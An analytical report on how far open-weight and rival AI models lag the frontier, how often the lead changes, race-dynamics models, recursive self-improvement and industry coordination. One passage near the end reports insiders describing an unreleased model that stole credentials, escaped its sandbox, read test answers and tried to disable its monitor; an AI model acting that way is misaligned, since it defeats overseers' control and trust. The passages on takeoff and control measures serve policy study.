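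The rise from three months to four doesn't establish that open-weight models have fallen further behind. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years, and Epoch AI gives it a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later one covers five months and uses a different method. The study of 17 benchmarks is better evidence of a widening gap because it applied one method throughout. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. In hacking, however, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the 2026 models.

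### Public tests make rivals look closer

The same study found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers train their models to do well on those tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, found it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

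| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
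| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly private | 46 | 63 | 79 |

Training towards the tests can't be the whole explanation. When every model scores above 90 percent on a test, their scores can't differ by much. On the hacking puzzles, which are public but hard, V4 Pro was about as far behind as on the private tests. DeepSeek also left CTF-Archive out of its own report, so part of the difference between two months and eight comes from which tests each side chose.

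To combine such results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. V4 Pro should therefore succeed about 24 percent of the time on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, and about 7 percent of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

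Private tests can also exaggerate a gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy may score below the original. But CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, so faulty hosting probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap it estimated. OpenAI's models could also have scored higher on FrontierMath, a supposedly private benchmark, because OpenAI had some access to it.

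A single public test can hide a model's lag in other skills. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the two government institutes published a joint test of its hacking, which placed it significantly below the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so for about 20.

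The institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into a gap in months. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so those models would have helped ordinary customers less than the scores suggest.

GLM-5.3 showed a similar contrast in August. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5 percent on the CyberGym test, but trailed both at turning them into working exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's broader hacking index later put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind.

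Open-weight models may also fall further behind as tasks get longer. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best models released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

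### Time before release

Outsiders count from the day a company releases a model, but the company may have been using it for months. The true lag, from one finished model to the other, is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the measured lag between releases is four months, but the leader waited three months to release its model and the follower waited one, the true lag is six months. OpenAI waited about seven months to release GPT-4, and a Chinese model first surpassed it 14 months after its release, so the true lag could have been as long as 21 months. Epoch AI warns that its estimates probably understate the gap because leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

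### How often first place changes hands

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, first place changed hands six times in less than 11 months.

| Company | Model that took first place | Date | Score | Days until another company overtook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 |
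| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | Still first in late May |

The six completed spells in the lead lasted 54 days on average. Google had also led for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, before o3. Anthropic moved ahead later in 2026. According to Raschka, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September were the first to reach the scores that Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched. Fable 5.2 was in first place in early December.

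Some of these changes in the lead are too small to trust. Grok 4 passed o3 by less than 0.2 points, far inside the margin of error. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 two points below Gemini 3 Pro. By those scores, OpenAI would not have retaken the lead that December.

Companies outside first place were seldom far behind. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, only matched GPT-5, which had come out three and a half months earlier, but Anthropic's next model, in February 2026, beat every model released before it. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was about two months behind. A general index also doesn't show what each company is best at, so a company in third place overall may be the best at programming.

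### What four months is worth

A lag of four months matters more when models are improving faster. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026.

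If the lag and the doubling time are both in months, the leader can handle tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 6.9 |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. A rival four months behind would manage about 18 hours at the older, slower rate of progress, but only 12 or 13 at the current rate. To stay as close as it was at the older rate, it would have to cut its lag to about two months.

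A lag can shrink in months while the gap in ability grows. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from 8 months to 5.5. If hacking ability had followed METR's two doubling times, the leader's advantage would have risen from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2.9. This is only an illustration, because METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work.

The calculation depends on the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's data. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the horizon would still grow by a factor of about 2.0 to 2.4 in four months. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler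 could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other fields. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project. A factor of 2.2 on these tasks doesn't make the leader's model 2.2 times as useful for office work.

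A broader but less precise measure supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported METR's estimate that general capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. When capabilities advance twice as fast, a rival that stays the same length of time behind trails by twice as many points.

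### What lags reveal about secrecy

After a model's release, secrecy kept an ability exclusive for at most as long as a rival took to match it. For o1-preview, on the tests where R1 matched it, that was 4.3 months.

But the lag doesn't show how a rival caught up. It would look the same whether the rival discovered the methods independently, hired someone who knew them, distilled the leader's model or stole the information. Nor does a long lag show that secrecy worked, since a rival may know every method but lack the chips to use them. OpenAI kept its methods secret for both GPT-4 and o1, yet Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4 and about four to match o1-preview. Something other than OpenAI's publication policy must account for most of that difference. One likely reason is that DeepSeek could build R1 on a base model it already had.

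Comparing companies with similar resources is more informative. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had a secret worth a year of progress that the other two could not match, that company should have stayed in first place far longer than 103 days. The companies may still have valuable secrets that offset each other, with one better at preparing data and another at reinforcement learning. A leak from one of them could then put a rival ahead, even though the secret's value had not been visible in the lags.

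Amazon's Ergo suggests that hardware isn't enough either. Amazon owns far more computing power than Moonshot, but its best open-weight model was almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's. Moonshot may have better methods, or it may have gained from distilling Claude, as American officials allege. Amazon may also have given Ergo only a small share of its chips.

A sudden change in containment would be a better test, and one came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic greatly strengthened their defences against distillation. If Chinese developers had depended on distillation, their next models should fall further behind, especially in programming, while American open-weight models built without it should not. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to show much of this effect.

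## Whether one firm could lead alone

From April 2025 to March 2026, no company that lost first place had held it for longer than 103 days. One firm could lead alone only if its rivals stopped catching up. In the most discussed scenario, a firm uses its best AI to do AI research, keeps the results to itself and pulls further ahead with each new model.

### The 2008 debate over "foom"

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this possibility on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that some AI, perhaps built by a small project, would begin to improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and within weeks or even hours it could far surpass everything else. They called this "foom".

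Yudkowsky thought the improvements would "stay local". Every AI project in 2008 had its own design, so an advance in one was of little use to the others. Even two AIs with identical code would store what they learned in different forms, and an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built another way. He also thought a small project would not need much hardware. He believed the hard part was finding the right algorithms, and guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer.

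Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then converge on the one that works. Once that happens, developers can copy and build on each other's work, and groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also thought intelligence required more accumulated knowledge than any one project could gather. Leaks and shared standards would limit how far a winner could get ahead, and rival projects could limit it further by buying shares in one another.

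Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the mathematics of growth. Yudkowsky gave a deliberately unrealistic example in which computer chips double in speed every 18 months and the engineers who design them are programs running on those chips. After the first doubling the engineers work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. The times add up to 36 months, when the speed would in theory be infinite, though physical limits would intervene in practice. Yudkowsky accepted that such a loop stalls if improvements run out. Hanson answered that dozens of things in an economy already speed each other up, and the result is usually still steady exponential growth. He argued that picking out two of them and ignoring diminishing returns makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

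### Whose predictions did better

Yudkowsky's arguments in 2008 implied that AI designs would stay incompatible and that progress would need little hardware, while Hanson's implied that designs would converge, methods would spread and computing power would matter a great deal. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds Hanson clearly ahead on these points. Nearly every developer now uses the transformer, so an improvement to it is useful to all of them, and the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

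Yudkowsky did better on two other questions. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts into a computer by hand, and had considered software copies of human brains slightly more likely to arrive first than AI written by programmers.

Some readers of the essay disputed the score on sharing. They pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two language models cannot pool what they know unless they began as copies of the same model. Otherwise, one can only train on the other's outputs. But the campaigns against Claude show that rivals will put great effort into getting a model's outputs alone.

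Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens once an AI can do AI research, and the years since 2008 have only begun to test it. He ruled out a path in which researchers push an AI up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human and a little beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an explosion. In 2026 AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Progress also sped up, but METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, not that it had leapt ahead within weeks. So far this looks more like the path Yudkowsky ruled out than the one he expected, though people still direct the research.

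Hanson never ruled out that one firm could lead alone. In a later essay, *How Different AGI Software*, he wrote that a small team could take a big share of world income, and keep it for a while, if advances in AI software came in bigger lumps than those in other software and applied to more of the economy. He saw no evidence of this and asked anyone who did to compile statistics on past software innovations.

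### What a large lead would be good for

A lone leader might be safer or more dangerous than many competing developers. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how secrecy and openness would affect the chance of one developer leading alone. Openness makes the race closer, because developers who can all use the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is spread fairly widely, and one company would find it hard to buy most of the world's supply. But a single firm can have a secret algorithm to itself, so secrecy makes a large lead more likely.

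A developer with a large lead can pause to work on safety without losing that lead. Bostrom imagined an AI whose safety controls take six months to build and can be built only after the rest of it is finished. A developer with close rivals would lose its lead by waiting, and if there were many rivals, at least one would probably go ahead without the controls. A large lead also lets a developer accept a handicap, such as a safe version of its AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

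By this standard, no firm has had a large lead recently. At the rate the lead changed in the year to March 2026, it would probably have changed three times during a six-month pause.

A firm far enough ahead to be careful could also keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Openness makes that less likely, but it ties influence more closely to existing wealth and political power, because whoever has money can buy computing power. Bostrom noted that openness could instead help a small group win if powerful computers are already plentiful and only one insight is missing, since the group would need to add only that insight to what everyone knows. Complete secrecy favours large organisations, because each group would have to discover everything itself.

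### A model of a dangerous race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study the link between a leader's margin and its caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

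A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

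1. To win, the second team must cut its precautions to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).
3. Cutting corners therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than Δ/e.
4. The leader keeps its precautions at Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to cut corners.

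A leader's caution is thus proportional to its margin. When hostility is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.3 can take precautions of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader with a margin of 1 or more can take complete precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster.

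| Teams | Range of skill (μ) | Hostility (e) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would change who wins, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it won. Weak teams take more risks once they know their own strength, and closely matched teams take more risks if they also know each other's. In the last row, where skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile, it is safer for every team to know everyone's strength than for each to know only its own.

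On these results, a firm that hides its best model might make the race safer, because rivals couldn't tell how close they were. Armstrong and colleagues add that such secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

The model assumes one race with one prize, but AI companies release one system after another, and a company in second place can still earn a great deal. The model also leaves out customers and regulators, who may punish a careless firm. In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had the strongest released system, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, which shows that a company in a close race can sometimes stop, at least briefly. The assumption that the first to finish wins everything would be more realistic if an early lead could help a company get further ahead.

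### How a withheld model could widen a lead

The argument that it could goes as follows.

1. A firm trains a model that is better than anything its rivals have.
2. It sets thousands of copies to work writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
3. It does not release the model. Rivals cannot distil it or rent it to speed up their own research, and they may not even know that such a model is possible.
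4. The firm finds better methods sooner, uses them to train a still better model, and starts again.

Without the third step, rivals could keep up much more easily. When a firm releases its best model, every competitor's engineers can start using something like it the same day, even if the terms of use forbid training on its outputs.

But the loop does not by itself lengthen a lead. Suppose two firms have equal resources and one reaches every stage three months before the other. If AI doubles the leader's pace of research at some stage, the follower's pace also doubles when it reaches that stage three months later. The follower is still three months behind, although each firm now makes twice as much progress in three months. To lengthen its lead, the leader has to use its head start to get something the follower cannot get by waiting, such as chips, customers or political support.

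Much therefore depends on how sudden the speed-up is. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that if AI improves gradually, ordinary political and economic competition will shape the outcome more than any one actor will, but that if it improves suddenly, nobody will have much warning.

Many people who accept that AI speeds up research doubt that progress will be sudden. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. It expects an oligopoly of two or perhaps three laboratories that have the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

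### How much research AI was doing in 2026

OpenAI announced in early September that it had built an "automated research intern". With some steering from a person, it can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person, according to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is less than half of a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI.

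If an agent did as much in a day as a researcher, OpenAI's research labour would have grown about fourfold. Under Tadepalli's formula, in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, this would make research about 2.2 times as fast with the same computing power. The real gain is probably smaller, because an agent that needs steering contributes less than a researcher. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, at roughly a doubling, but part of that could come from extra computing power.

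The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that within a year or two AI agents would expand each laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 13 times as fast if computing power for experiments stayed the same. That computing power might shrink, since the agents would need many of the chips that experiments now use.

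Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to a blogger's notes, *Recursive self-improvement*. He bases this on many separate signs of progress, such as tests of programming and of running experiments, but no single result shows that the whole process of training a successor works.

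### What the companies have kept inside

The clearest claim that a withheld model gave a firm an advantage comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Liberty reported that he called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its release. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some products at its autumn developer conference instead of in mid-2027. This is one manager's account of product plans, and products can ship early even if the underlying research hasn't sped up as much.

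Anthropic has also used models that were not available to outsiders. Its August risk report described an internal "Model 2" that performed better than Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

Mathematics has given outsiders a better idea of what unreleased models can do. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a GPT model that it had never released. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) reported that the team behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, had confirmed the result.

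This evidence doesn't show how many months ahead the internal models are. A company can give its own mathematicians far more computing time than a customer could afford, so the results may come partly from the extra computing time and partly from a better model. And if OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back models of similar quality, they gain an advantage over other companies but not over each other.

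Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to keep the strongest models internal. More than two dozen people told Mills that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Huxiu reports that both companies have discussed keeping their best models internal and selling only business or science products built on them. One idea at OpenAI is to make Codex the only way to access its models.

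Such products would bring in money while giving distillers less to copy. A customer could order software or an analysis but could not put thousands of chosen questions directly to the model. A rival could still learn something from the finished work, since a student model can learn a good deal without full reasoning traces.

A model that is too dangerous to release may also be a poor research assistant. Insiders described an unreleased Anthropic model that stole login details, broke out of its isolated environment and read the answers to a difficult test in order to score well on it. It then tried to switch off the program monitoring it. A firm that relies on such a model has to check whether each promising result is genuine, which takes up much of the time the model saves. Several insiders also thought that using these models internally was as dangerous as releasing them.

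### What stands in a lone leader's way

A firm that withholds its best model has to earn its income from its second best, which it can do only while the second best is good enough to sell. If its internal model is four months ahead of anything its rivals have, after about four months a rival will be selling something just as good, and customers will begin to leave. This limits how long the firm can withhold the model, unless the model has widened the lead by then.

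Google is the main exception, because its advertising revenue could pay for a model it never sold. It also owns its data centres and designs its own AI chips, although it depends on outside factories to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors and suppliers, many of whom also deal with their competitors. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to nearly everyone. Suppliers generally prefer several large customers to one, since a lone customer could dictate prices. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic while developing their own models, an arrangement close to the cross-ownership Hanson recommended to soften a race.

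Staff can still take what they know to a rival, and rivals would value a lone leader's staff more than anyone else's. If AI agents take over most of the research, less knowledge may leak this way, because agents do not move to other firms and fewer people would need to know the methods. But most of the firm's knowledge would then be in the agents' weights and the records of their experiments, and a thief could take both at once.

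Competition law is a weaker obstacle than it might seem. American law does not punish a company for winning a monopoly with a better product, and it rarely requires a company to share an invention with competitors. It does forbid a dominant firm from shutting rivals out, for instance by tying up the supply of chips with exclusive contracts, and the authorities can block the firm from buying its rivals. European law can occasionally also force a dominant firm to supply something that others cannot do without. But competition cases usually take years, and a lead in AI might become decisive much sooner.

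Governments can act sooner if they are frightened enough. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if most people shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger, states would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. He added that most people would see a plan for world domination by AI as an act of war if they took it seriously, however kind the planners' intentions.

Some of the groundwork for intervention has begun. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, discussed proposals from the think tank IFP on how the United States should prepare for automated AI research. The proposals would help a government notice that research was speeding up and slow it down in a crisis. A government might instead decide to protect a national champion by giving it better security against spies and priority access to scarce chips. This would remove several of a lone leader's other obstacles, but the government would probably expect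 some control over the firm in return.

### When one firm would stay ahead

One firm could pull away only if its AI sped up its research much more than rivals' AI sped up theirs. That does not seem to be happening now. OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents heavily, and they announced major mathematical results from unreleased models within seven weeks of each other.

The firm would also need an advance that rivals could not soon reproduce, the kind of large lump Hanson asked for evidence of. Reasoning models were the biggest recent candidate, but about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek had a preview model that matched it on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek released R1 two months later. A company that had kept o1 secret might have stayed ahead longer, because OpenAI showed rivals where to look by announcing it.

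Even a lead of a few months might be enough for one firm to lead alone if AI sped up research enough during that time. Suppose a firm gets a model that speeds up its research four months before its rivals get one. If the model doubles the pace of research, the firm gains an extra four months of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rivals start to speed up. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the firm gains an extra three years, which it might use to secure chips, customers or political protection that rivals could not win back. The estimates for 2026 are much closer to a doubling than to a tenfold increase.

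## Whether a small group of coordinated firms could lead

Several firms already share the lead in AI without having agreed to. First place has changed hands repeatedly since April 2025. Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of Congress that the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. The test was still hard enough to separate them, since Anthropic's Mythos soon scored 93 percent.

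The leading AI companies are level partly because knowledge leaks between them, including through staff who change jobs, and partly because they have similar resources and often reach the same ideas independently. Any of them would pull ahead if it could. Members of a coordinated cluster would stay level because they had agreed to share knowledge or follow common rules. The two arrangements can't be told apart from test scores, but they would differ when one company made a breakthrough, because a member of a cluster would have to share it or wait for the others.

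### Shared suppliers and investors

The leading companies buy from the same suppliers and often have the same shareholders. In November 2025 Microsoft, which then owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings, but had no voting rights or board seat.

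Most of these deals move money and hardware rather than methods. A cloud company may store a developer's weights on its servers, but its contract does not let it study them. But some engineering knowledge spreads through chip design. Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to adapt Anthropic's models and Nvidia's future chips to each other, and Nvidia will also sell those chips to Anthropic's competitors.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest case of one developer agreeing to share its technical secrets with another, but the knowledge goes mainly from OpenAI to Microsoft, in return for money and computing power. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI),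 meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Microsoft was also free to build its own advanced AI.

Shared ownership could also make a race less dangerous, because a company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, reducing hostility from 1 to 0.5 lets a leader with a margin of 0.3 raise its precautions from 0.3 to 0.6. But a 14 percent stake leaves 86 percent of the rival's profits to others, so the effect of such a stake is probably small.

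### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest the industry has to a standing club. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has provided more than $10 million for research on AI security and evaluation. All six members have signed a voluntary March 2025 agreement to exchange confidential information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement. The first is faults in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards. The second is attempts to steal or tamper with models. The third is dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Members don't have to explain how they train their models, but when one reports that a model has a dangerous ability, its competitors also learn that the ability is within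 reach.

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A distiller can spread its requests over several companies so that no single company sees much. The companies can recognise that the requests belong to one campaign by comparing suspicious accounts and payment details. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to do more of this.

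The exchange therefore helps each member keep its AI IP to itself. The companies cooperate to stop outsiders from learning their methods, but they still hide those methods from each other.

### The White House accord

The second formal tie sets rules. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it asks for:

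1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor tests the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It originally had no deadlines either, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the directors' meetings by then, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out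 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord doesn't require companies to share training methods. But they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and some technical knowledge could pass between them at those meetings. For example, explaining how to stop a model from misbehaving during reinforcement learning might also reveal something about the training. An auditor that worked for several signatories would learn secrets from all of them, so its security would matter as much as theirs.

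Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Forum and have signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, while Nvidia and SpaceX have signed only the accord. No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or has signed the accord.

### An agreement to slow down?

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the leading companies adopt common safety standards and limits on how fast AI could improve. His proposal was more ambitious than the later accord. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic,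 Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

The firmest promise was to allow independent inspection. Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Each company can keep that promise on its own, but a common limit on the speed of AI development would require an agreement on how to measure progress, which the companies have not announced.

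### Proposals for a closer union

OpenAI once promised to go further than any of these arrangements. Its 2018 charter said OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

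If OpenAI kept this promise, it would bring its methods, staff and perhaps its computing power to the leader. The leader would also have a more secure lead, since one of its closest rivals would have left the race. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project was close enough to AGI and safe enough, and it could easily find a reason to say no. Jack Clark forecasts that AI will probably be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028, which is already close to the charter's example if such a system would count as AGI. OpenAI also now has investors and thousands of shareholding employees, so withdrawing from the race would be far more expensive than it would have been in 2018.

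Others have proposed a joint public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in the 1950s because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. A similar AI laboratory could pool public money, computing power and researchers, and all its members would learn the same methods.

CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI laboratory that followed the same rule would give its methods to everyone, including countries that paid nothing. One that kept its methods secret could offer its members an advantage, but it would have to vet staff from many countries and trust every government involved. It would also need far more money than CERN, whose budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year is much less than a leading AI company spends on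 computing.

A single government could more easily keep a joint project secret. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Under such a programme, the government could let researchers from several companies work together in secure buildings, and it could decide which methods each company learned. But it would have to persuade or force the companies to hand over their most valuable property, and then settle who owned the results.

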